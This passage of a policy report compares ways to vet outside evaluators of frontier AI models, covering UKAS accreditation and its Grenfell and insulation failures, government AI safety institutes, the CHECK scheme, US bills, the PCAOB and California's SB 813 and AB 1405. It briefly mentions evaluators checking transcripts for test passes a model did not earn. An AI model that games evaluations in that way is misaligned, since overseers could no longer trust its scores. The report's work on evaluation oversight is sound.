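UKAS has already taken one AI programme from pilot to accreditation, for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were nearing completion and 12 more were working through their applications. It had formed a technical advisory committee and hired specialists on contract, and it was witnessing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI, the British standards and certification company, was the first of the seven to be accredited. BMTA, a trade association for testing laboratories, announced the accreditation in January 2026 in *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*.

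The first UKAS accreditation came about 25 months after ISO published the standard in December 2023. UKAS had the advantage of starting with a finished international standard, and its applicants included established firms that had been certifying other kinds of management system for years. A programme for testing frontier models would begin without an agreed test method, and many of its applicants would never have dealt with an accreditor. However, ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to validate its own method, so UKAS would not have to wait for an international committee to write one.

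BSI's accreditation covers audits of how a company manages AI. Neither UKAS nor BSI has to test a model, and the programme does not accredit testing laboratories.

A laboratory that tests AI may hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for other work, such as software or security testing, and mention it when advertising its AI services. A buyer should look in the laboratory's schedule, the published version of its scope, for the words "AI model", the property measured and the method. If these are missing, the laboratory's AI results are not accredited, though they may still be good.

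### Why the British government chose to certify people first

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of outside AI assessments: supporting professional certification or registration for individual assessors, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and encouraging accreditation of whole firms. It chose the first for the near term and judged the market not yet mature enough to get the full benefit of the other two.

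The government objected to certifying processes because it can be slow and expensive, and because assessors often combine methods to suit the customer. A certificate also fixes a method while best practice is still changing, and may suggest a consensus that does not exist. The government doubted accreditation too, as it thought the market was too young and varied for one set of requirements and had few standards for accredited firms to work to. It thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible option in the near term, citing the UKAS pilot as an example.

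This reasoning applies only partly to frontier evaluators. The government was thinking about a market of 524 companies doing many kinds of work. There are far fewer frontier evaluators, and an accreditor can write a narrow scope for each, so variety is a weaker objection here. The shortage of standards and the worry about false consensus are still strong objections. A UKAS symbol on a capability report could persuade a minister that experts agree on how to measure hacking ability.

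Certifying individual testers doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, because a qualified tester may work for an evaluator that has a poor set of tasks, only a week's access to the model and a contract that lets the developer veto publication. There was also no qualification for testers to take. The government asked a new consortium to spend its first year laying the groundwork, including a code of ethics and a skills framework, and thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away.

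UKAS welcomed the roadmap and presented its pilot as part of the same plan. Gantley promised an approach that would be "robust, practical and responsive to rapid technological change". UKAS did not address the government's doubts about the market's maturity in its reply. It accredited BSI four months later, which showed that it could complete an AI programme, but in the one area the government had already identified as feasible.

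UKAS also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it would earn fees from any new programme. UKAS and a trade body for testing and certification firms lead the AIQI Consortium, an international group that promotes standards and accreditation for AI. The government wants its own consortium to work closely with that group.

### What UKAS missed before and after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. UKAS had accredited the British Board of Agrément, which certified the tower's cladding panels. It had also accredited the Building Research Establishment, which ran large-scale fire tests on wall systems containing two insulation products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that UKAS had not followed its own policies and had relied too much on trust.

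UKAS's policy was to watch a live fire test at BRE at least once every four years. It planned to watch one every year from 2011 to 2016 but managed only one, in 2016, and has no record of watching any between 2008 and 2011. When its assessors attended, they found that BRE had no formal written procedure for the test. UKAS should also have assessed the BBA's work on walls and cladding every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it did so only once, in 2009.

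More frequent visits might not have been enough, because UKAS's assessors could not tell what BBA staff should have done. Staff were supposed to follow the steps behind an earlier "Leader" certificate for the same type of product, but no separate document set those steps out, and the contract for the cladding panels contained little more than headings such as "behaviour under fire". The assessors therefore tended to check the BBA's general paperwork instead of whether its technical judgements were sound. An assessor would have the same difficulty with an AI evaluator whose method statement read "elicit the model's maximum cyber capability".

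UKAS returned to the BBA in July 2017, weeks after the fire, to examine the cladding certificate. Its assessors required two corrections, both of which the BBA had already identified. They reported that suitable test data supported the certificate, but didn't notice that the fire certificates supplied with the original application covered panels fixed with rivets and not panels folded into "cassettes". The lead assessor had worked at the BBA until 2012, a period that the review covered. UKAS's rules allowed assessors to review a former employer after two years. The Inquiry called the choice of assessor unwise and the assessment "too lenient".

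UKAS did not follow through on problems at BRE. Its assessors repeatedly criticised BRE's internal audits between 2012 and 2016, but UKAS never made BRE find out why the failures kept recurring. In October 2020, the insulation maker Kingspan told BRE that it was withdrawing several test reports because the material tested had not been representative of what it sold. UKAS learned of this the following March, when a manager saw an article in the construction press. It sent an assessor, but BRE objected to his report, and UKAS replaced it with a milder version without consulting him. UKAS later withdrew that version too and left any criticism to the next routine assessment, where the same assessor made numerous adverse findings.

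These findings concern expertise as well as diligence. UKAS's construction committee, which was supposed to advise on technical matters, had not discussed fire testing or the fire safety of building products since 2000. A UKAS committee on AI could also neglect important technical questions if its members knew management systems well but none had ever tested a model.

### Certified installers, defective homes

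The second failure came to light in 2024. Under two British schemes, energy suppliers paid for insulation in people's homes. UKAS accredited the bodies that certified the installers. Inspectors later examined 758 projects. From the results, officials estimated that there were major defects in 98% of the homes with external wall insulation (between 22,000 and 23,000 homes) and 29% of those with internal wall insulation, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025).

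UKAS was two steps away from the installers, and other organisations had more direct duties. TrustMark, the company that ran the quality scheme, audited projects and held the data. Gantley told the MPs, "we do not monitor the market; we accredit the certification bodies". He apologised for UKAS's part in the failure but maintained that it had fulfilled its role. UKAS started unannounced visits to the certification bodies only after TrustMark raised the alarm in October 2024.

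That defence accurately describes accreditation, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on it. Each organisation in the chain could do its job as written and the final product could still be dangerous. TWinFM reported that installers had also found they could "game" the audits in the middle of the chain by holding certificates from several bodies or moving between them. Evaluators choosing among competing American accreditors would have a similar opportunity one level up.

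The buyer's role may have mattered even more. Two other government schemes had similar quality arrangements but gave the money to housing associations and local councils. The National Audit Office reported major defects in 12% of the external wall insulation installed under those schemes. The schemes differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the energy suppliers had no specific duty to check quality beyond confirming that an installer was on TrustMark's register. A law that only required AI developers to hire an accredited evaluator would give them just as little reason to check further.

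### Changes at UKAS, and a better visit

UKAS has changed a good deal since the fire. It revised how it carries out assessments through an internal programme called PACE. Its contracts now make clear that confidentiality does not bind it in cases of fraud or danger to people's health or safety. Before the fire it did not publish its reasons for suspending an organisation. UKAS's *PAS 2030 scheme update* (2025) introduced assessments every three months for the certifiers of insulation installers. The certifiers must submit lists of planned inspections, and UKAS picks which ones to witness.

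It is less clear whether the changes work. In November 2024, a month after UKAS learned the scale of the insulation failures, European peer evaluators carried out the review they conduct every four years. UKAS kept its international status, and reports that the evaluators gave positive feedback on PACE. Although passing such a review is evidence that an accreditor runs a proper process, it is poor evidence that the organisations it accredits do good work. The UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) concluded that UKAS needed to do more to show that PACE had been effective.

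The government now plans to have a regulator license every British body that tests or certifies construction products. UKAS accreditation would count as part of the evidence for a licence. The regulator would also oversee UKAS's accreditation work in construction and review its performance, and the government expects UKAS to carry out more audits and more unannounced and randomised inspections. Neither British investigation covered ANAB, so they are no evidence that it has the same faults. ANAB assesses against the same international standards, and a customer could ask it how often it witnesses live work and who chooses which jobs it witnesses.

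An accreditor would have less excuse for not watching live tests in AI than UKAS had with fire tests, which need a full-scale wall and a burn hall. A technical assessor could arrive unannounced, pick 20 of the laboratory's 600 tasks and have the staff run them on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so no developer would need to give permission. The assessor could compare the scores with the laboratory's earlier results for that model, allowing for random variation, and then read the transcripts for passes the model didn't earn. This would take a day or two and require an assessor with enough expertise to have written the tasks.

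## Having a government AI safety institute vet evaluators

The main reason to have an AI safety institute vet evaluators is its technical expertise. Institutes employ people whose job is to write hacking tasks, which few accreditation assessors could do. But institutes differ so much in funding, legal power and political protection that a plan which works in the UK could fail in the US.

### What three institutes can do now

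ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for its tasks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That would put AISI's funding at roughly $60–90 million a year, depending on which US figure is right.

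AISI has used its funding to build a large testing operation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models in 2023–25. AISI also wrote Inspect, free software that other evaluators can use to run model tests. But it tests models by agreement, so a developer can refuse.

CAISI also relies on agreements with AI developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these let the government evaluate models before release, and that older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under revised terms. CAISI works with outside evaluators too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through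 CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the data company Scale AI released a test of chemistry risk developed through such a partnership.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they cover the whole Act and many are not model testers. It has sought outside help with testing through contracts worth about €9 million.

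The Act already requires a small amount of vetting. The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI companies. The vetting covers only these experts, so an evaluator that a developer hires gains no status from it.

### How an institute would vet an evaluator

The institute would first publish its criteria, so that applicants know what to prepare and the public can see what approval means. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before February 2025, describes several practices that could become criteria. For example, AISI keeps the tasks it uses to improve a model's performance separate from those it scores, because a laboratory that tunes its prompts on the scored tasks will overestimate the model. It also checks automatic graders against marks from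 human experts.

In the same piece, AISI judged that the science was not yet mature enough for evaluations to certify a model as safe. An institute can still approve evaluators if the approval covers only a narrow task, such as measuring how many hacking tasks a model solves.

Next, the institute would review the applicant's methods. Reviewers would ask the imaginary laboratory with 600 hacking tasks which real attacks each group of tasks represents. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so 600 tasks on one type of flaw would not support a conclusion about a model's hacking ability in general.

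The institute would then repeat some of the tests. If the model solves about 36% of the tasks and the institute reran only 20 of them, its score could differ from the laboratory's by as much as 30 percentage points through chance alone. With 150 tasks, the margin falls to about 11 points. The margin is 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. This is an upper limit, because many tasks come out the same way every time. An assessor who reruns 20 tasks in a day can therefore catch only large errors.

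AISI's testing tiers suggest how an institute could limit the resources it spends on vetting. Automated tests, including quality checks and reporting, take one or two weeks. If the results are worrying, AISI moves on to manual work and then, if necessary, to expert red-teaming that can last several weeks. An institute could similarly rerun every evaluator's tests automatically and investigate more deeply only where the scores differ.

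Checking security is at least as important, because an evaluator may hold a version of a model without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from giving outsiders access, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. They assign each countermeasure to the developer, the evaluator or both, so an institute could use the evaluator's countermeasures as a checklist. It might ask an evaluator for the date its last contract ended and the log showing when its access stopped. The risks are real, although Google supported this work and developers have an interest in strict rules for evaluators.

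Finally, the institute would publish a list of approved evaluators with the scope of each approval, and remove those that no longer met the criteria. It would also have to decide whether a removed evaluator's earlier reports still counted.

A policy framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026) includes a lighter option, in which a government agency reviews the evaluator's qualifications when it examines the evaluation. This needs no licensing system, but the review, like a court case in Illinois, comes after the work is done. With an approved list, the developer would know beforehand whether its evaluator was acceptable.

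The work would need few people. If vetting each evaluator took 40 working days a year, vetting a dozen would take 480 days, or between two and three full-time staff. But those staff would have to be experienced testers, and CAISI in particular has few to spare.

### The CHECK scheme for penetration testers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, already approves private companies for penetration testing, which resembles safeguard testing. Penetration testers break into a customer's systems with permission and report how they did it. Under the NCSC's CHECK scheme, approved companies test systems for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

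The testers must hold security clearance and qualifications that the NCSC recognises. A qualified team leader runs each test, and leaders qualify separately for infrastructure and web applications. The company must use recognised methods and write its reports to a set standard. Most of these requirements have an obvious equivalent for AI evaluators, though some would be hard to copy.

| CHECK requirement | Version for AI evaluators | Difficulty |
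|---|---|---|
| Recognised qualifications | An exam in elicitation, grading and statistics | Nobody has agreed what the exam should contain |
| A qualified leader in each speciality | Separate leaders for cyber, biology and safeguards | A ten-person evaluator may have only one |
| Security clearance | Clearance for staff who see dangerous biology or secret threat information | Many evaluators and their staff are outside the UK |
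| Recognised methods and reports | An approved method and a fixed report format | Methods may change every few months |
| Public bodies that need a CHECK test | A law or contract that requires an approved evaluator | Most frontier developers are American and need not use a British list |

The last row may matter most. CHECK has influence because the government buys many penetration tests and can insist on approved companies. If AISI published an equally good list of AI evaluators, developers might ignore it.

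CHECK has also had trouble with its exams. In August 2020 someone posted files online that appeared to come from NCC Group, a large CHECK company. The files included notes on exams set by CREST, an industry body whose qualifications counted towards CHECK status. CREST suspended some of its exams and investigated. If candidates can rehearse the questions, passing is no longer good evidence that they can break into an unfamiliar system. An institute that vetted AI evaluators with a fixed set of trial tasks would face the same problem and need to replace the tasks regularly.

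A second weakness is that CHECK approves the company and its people, but the customer still helps decide what they test. A department can leave its oldest and weakest server out of the contract. A developer could likewise keep a risky internal model away from an approved evaluator.

### The American draft that would have made CAISI the licensor

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, is the clearest legal text giving an institute this role. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that CAISI would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), a term also used in California's SB 813, and that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the IVOs would check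 whether a developer complied with the law and assess whether its safety framework was adequate.

CAISI could revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence in a material way, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. To address CAISI's shortage of money and staff, the draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, up to ten times its present budget, plus fees from IVOs and large developers. It also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

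The plan changed on 23 July, when Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no further action by September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor, so CAISI has no power to license anyone.

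The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still useful to anyone designing a scheme because it is more detailed than the summary of the June draft. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, including those on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

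The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that assessed models reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation, but no evaluator can ensure that, because the developer controls the model. The Under Secretary must also revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified falls short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would punish careless approvals, but it would also encourage IVOs to list every imaginable weakness to protect themselves.

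The licence would also cover only part of the work. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The annual compliance audit, which also applies to smaller developers, would require only a third party with "demonstrated competence", a phrase Illinois also uses without defining it.

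### What an institute can see that others cannot

Another reason to use institutes, besides their testing experience, is that some of the best evidence about threats is secret. AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information to assess risks. An intelligence agency may know which step in making a weapon real groups have failed at, and a vetting team with clearance could check whether an evaluator's biology tasks covered that step. An assessor without clearance could confirm only that the tasks looked reasonable to outside biologists.

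A cleared team could also handle tasks that would be dangerous to publish. But an evaluator might lose its approval for reasons it was not allowed to read. The institute would need a way to explain such decisions, perhaps to a cleared representative of the evaluator, so that the evaluator could contest them properly.

### An institute that licenses its rivals

Suppose AISI tests a model and finds little danger, and a private evaluator then uses better elicitation and gets a score twice as high. When the evaluator's approval comes up for renewal a few months later, the reviewers are colleagues of the people whose finding it contradicted. Even if the reviewers act fairly, the evaluator has reason to worry, and it may not report the next result that contradicts AISI's.

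Institutes and private evaluators also compete for testers and for the short period of access that developers allow before release. An institute might treat its own methods as the standard and mark down evaluators that use different ones. This would be a serious loss in a young field, where a second method may expose a mistake in the first. CAISI would also be judging Scale AI, a company it had partnered with and in which Meta, a frontier developer, bought a 49% stake in 2025.

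The usual reply is to separate licensing from testing. Licensing staff would have their own head and budget, and the institute's testers could advise on technical points but not vote. An outside panel could decide any case in which the institute had tested the same model as the applicant. In the United States, the licensing office could be NVLAP, which already accredits laboratories and, like CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. NVLAP could make the decisions and borrow CAISI's experts as assessors.

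Separation is easier for a large institute. AISI could probably assign a few experienced testers to licensing for two years at a time without crippling its other work. At CAISI, the same few people might have to write the tests, judge the applicants and answer the appeals, even if the organisation chart separated those roles.

Staff would also move between the institute and the firms it licensed. FAI, another think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would draw experts from AI companies and safety institutes into private IVOs. These hires would improve the IVOs, but an official who hoped to join one would have a reason to be lenient with it.

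### Orders from the government of the day

A second objection is that politicians can redirect an institute, and CAISI's recent history is the best evidence for it. According to Transformer, in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements without explaining why, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

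In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reported ban on publication with two senior White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. That account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the public events.

An administration that disliked a developer could use a government licensing office to delay approval of the developer's evaluator, or to rush through a friendlier one. Secrecy would be a problem even without bad intent, because evaluators cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether an institute is applying them fairly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework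 it completed in August.

Putting the institute into law would help only if the law limits who can interfere. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a separate Obernolte bill that would establish CAISI by statute and authorise its funding, making it harder to abolish. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the June draft, and the new Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. Neither arrangement would have prevented the pressures of 2026. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes one outside check in the Act, an annual report to Congress by the head of its audit office on the market for IVOs and their independence from the industry. A similar review of licensing decisions would be more useful against political pressure.

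AISI has not had a comparable year, but it is also part of a government department. Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and they could change its priorities again without asking Parliament. The EU AI Office answers to the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

### Testing by invitation

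In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. The article gave no reason for Anthropic's decision. On the day it was published, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

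The refusal came three months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory, qualified third-party testing of powerful models, in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because he was describing a future law and AISI's tests are voluntary. But the episode shows that a voluntary institute can do little when a developer turns it down, even one that favours outside testing.

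An institute that depends on developers' invitations would have to be careful not to offend them. If AISI withdrew approval from a developer's regular evaluator, the developer might stop sharing models before release. The same could happen at CAISI, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* presents as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. That role would make it awkward for CAISI to reject a developer's chosen evaluator.

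Vetting needs less from developers than testing does. The evaluator applies for approval and hands over its tasks and records, and the institute can rerun many of the tests on open-weight models. A refusal like Anthropic's would therefore not stop an institute from vetting evaluators. But it would cut the institute's testers off from the newest models, and they would eventually be unable to tell whether an evaluator's methods worked on those models.

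A legal right of access would solve most of this. The European Commission can already demand access, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Letting the licensor accompany the IVOs would be sensible, because it could then watch a real assessment without needing the developer's permission.

### Replacing private evaluators with the institute

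Anthropic's framework recommends exploring a licensing system, ratings, and random assignment of evaluators. It takes the idea of a stronger institute further by also recommending that governments build the capacity to do the evaluations themselves. A government function could "eventually supplement or even substitute for" independent evaluators. If it replaced them, there would be few private firms left to vet.

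Government vetting would stop developers from shopping for the most generous evaluator. Whether an institute could handle the work depends on how much it took on. Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, with an outside review. For the six companies that signed the White House pledge, that would mean about 12 reviews a year. AISI has tested 30 models in about two years, which is a similar rate, but a full risk review would take longer than many model tests because it also covers a developer's safeguards and reasoning. CAISI could not do these reviews on its current budget. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year even without taking over the whole field.

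The sponsors of the American bills prefer private firms. Representative Trahan's office (2026) argues that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can draw on the same innovation as the developers. That is plausible for hiring and buying equipment, though private firms also have to keep their customers happy. The more serious problem with replacing private firms with a government institute is that nobody would be left to contradict the institute. If ministers told it to stop publishing, as the White House told CAISI, the public would lose its only outside account of what the models could do. Of the two options Anthropic suggests, having the institute supplement private firms is safer than having it replace them. If the institute does a large share of the testing, somebody else should accredit its laboratory.

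## Creating a new oversight body for AI evaluators

A purpose-built body would not test models itself, so it would not be judging its competitors as an AI safety institute might. It could also hire for a single field, whereas UKAS has to cover fields from soil testing to cladding. But it would start with no staff and no track record, and either a legislature or an industry would have to pay for it. The proposals range from a regulator with strong legal powers to a voluntary badge for firms. Advocates most often model the body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects audit firms.

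### How the PCAOB works

Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after the same auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that turned out to be false. Until then, American audit firms had largely reviewed one another's work. Congress ended that arrangement in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, approves its rules and budget, and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Only two of the five may be accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority.

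| Power | How the PCAOB uses it | Version for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm must register before it audits a listed company, and must disclose its clients, fees and past disciplinary cases | The evaluator discloses which developers it has worked for, what they paid or lent it, and any limits on what it may publish |
| Standards | The board writes auditing standards, which the SEC approves | Rules on validating tasks, time spent on elicitation, and reporting |
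| Inspection | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, at least every three years for the rest | Inspectors pick finished evaluations, read the transcripts and rerun some tasks |
| Discipline | Fines, bans on individuals, loss of registration | The same, plus suspension for one kind of work only |
| Funding | Mostly a levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value | A levy on frontier developers |

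The PCAOB also charges audit firms an application fee and an annual fee, and publishes a notice when it refuses a registration.

The PCAOB differs from an ordinary register mainly in its power to inspect. Its inspectors select mostly audits they consider risky, and some at random. They read the auditor's files, question the staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They don't redo the audit, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. An inspector of AI evaluators could similarly check whether the laboratory that wrote a capability report had good enough grounds to write "below threshold". The inspector would need the transcripts and grading records, but in Illinois a developer can prevent its compliance auditor from taking equivalent material away.

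The PCAOB's publication rules would not suit a body overseeing AI evaluators. The public part of an inspection report describes deficient audits without naming the companies, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was involved. The PCAOB also keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses it within 12 months, whereas a developer choosing an evaluator would want to know about problems such as untrained staff sooner.

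### Whether inspection improved audits

In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. In 2024, the rate was 39%. For the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors focus on audits that are more likely to have problems, so these rates don't represent audits in general. They are still high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections. Inspectors examining AI evaluators for the first time should expect to find at least as many problems.

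Research suggests that inspection improves audits, though it measures quality indirectly. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their countries refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The threat of inspection seems to have improved audits, which is encouraging for a small body that could inspect only occasionally.

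Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after PCAOB inspections began. This is evidence that investors trusted the earnings reports more, which doesn't necessarily mean the reports were more accurate. AI evaluations have no equivalent of a share price to show whether readers believe them.

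Inspection also drives firms away. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They tended to be worse than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients got better audits from their next auditor. A market with thousands of audit firms could absorb the loss. If three of a dozen frontier evaluators left because of the paperwork, a speciality such as biological testing might be left with one provider, and the firms that left would not necessarily be the worst.

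The PCAOB has had two other problems that an AI body should expect. First, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in its internal training exams. An AI inspector could reduce the risk by drawing its sample of tasks on the day of the visit. Second, the PCAOB was slow to replace the profession's existing standards, which it adopted as a stopgap in 2003. Many were still in force almost 20 years later. Provisional criteria for AI evaluators should therefore have an expiry date.

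The PCAOB still registers and inspects firms, but Congress came close to abolishing it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. The SEC later changed the board's leadership and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%, to roughly $362 million. Far fewer people would be used to relying on a new AI body, so it would have fewer defenders.

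### SB 813: designation without inspection

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 give an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, a few powers like the PCAOB's. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". Under SB 813, hiring an IVO, an auditor the state has designated as expert, is voluntary.

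By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish what an applicant needs to submit and the criteria for becoming an IVO. An applicant will have to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, with documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
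- employs or contracts people with sufficient technical expertise
- manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones
- is independent of the party it assesses, which may pay it a market rate but may not tie payment to the result

The law leaves the agency to decide how much expertise is "sufficient". To do so, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but their employers would be the IVOs' customers.

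The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. However, the law gives the agency no specific power to inspect an IVO's files and no duty to visit. Each IVO must send an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarise its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but does not have to include any evaluations. An IVO that wrote excellent procedures and ignored them could go unnoticed until somebody complained. The agency could fix part of this by making access to files a condition of designation, if its legal powers allow it.

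The law's definitions may also confuse the evaluators who would be most useful. An IVO is a kind of "AI auditor", which the law defines as somebody who conducts "covered" audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures hacking ability does no such audits. Under another clause, IVOs don't have to audit compliance to register, so the agency could probably admit the laboratory. The agency should state this in its criteria so that capability testers don't have to guess whether to apply.

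*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework will establish IVOs, among other things. But SB 813 sets a deadline only for the criteria, 1 January 2028, and not for the agency to designate any IVOs.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an IVO's audit to a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. That could be valuable to a company facing a large claim, and it may be the main reason developers hire IVOs.

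### AB 1405: registration with a ban behind it

The second law makes registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 for anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Checking whether a large developer follows its safety framework would probably count as a covered audit, because California already requires large developers to write and follow one, but capability tests probably would not. The requirement would therefore apply mainly to compliance auditors and not to the laboratories that test capabilities, whose methods are hardest for a customer to judge.

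To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives its contact details and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also lists any accreditations it holds and supplies an operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency does not have to check any of this before it issues a registration number, and it must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. An evaluator could still advertise itself as "registered with the State of California", and it would have to print its registration number on its advertisements.

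The stricter rules apply once an auditor starts work. It may not audit a system it helped design, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter under audit. Its people may not seek a job with the developer during the audit, and its team must collectively have the necessary expertise. The auditor must describe in its report any gaps in the evidence or access it was given, and keep its supporting records for ten years. If California appointed an inspector, those records would provide the evidence the inspector needs.

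Suppose an employee reports that a registered firm approved a developer's controls even though nobody on its team understood AI. The law protects the employee from retaliation. The agency may investigate, and if it finds a violation, it must give the firm written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest its removal. A firm that loses its registration must stop doing covered audits. The agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

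Accounting firms, by contrast, can meet the law's requirements on independence and competence by complying with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that a firm has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the board warned in 2025 that the bill could lead to overlapping regulation. The final text reduces the overlap, but it leaves accountants to decide whether another accountant knew enough about AI.

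### How the seven-member commission disappeared

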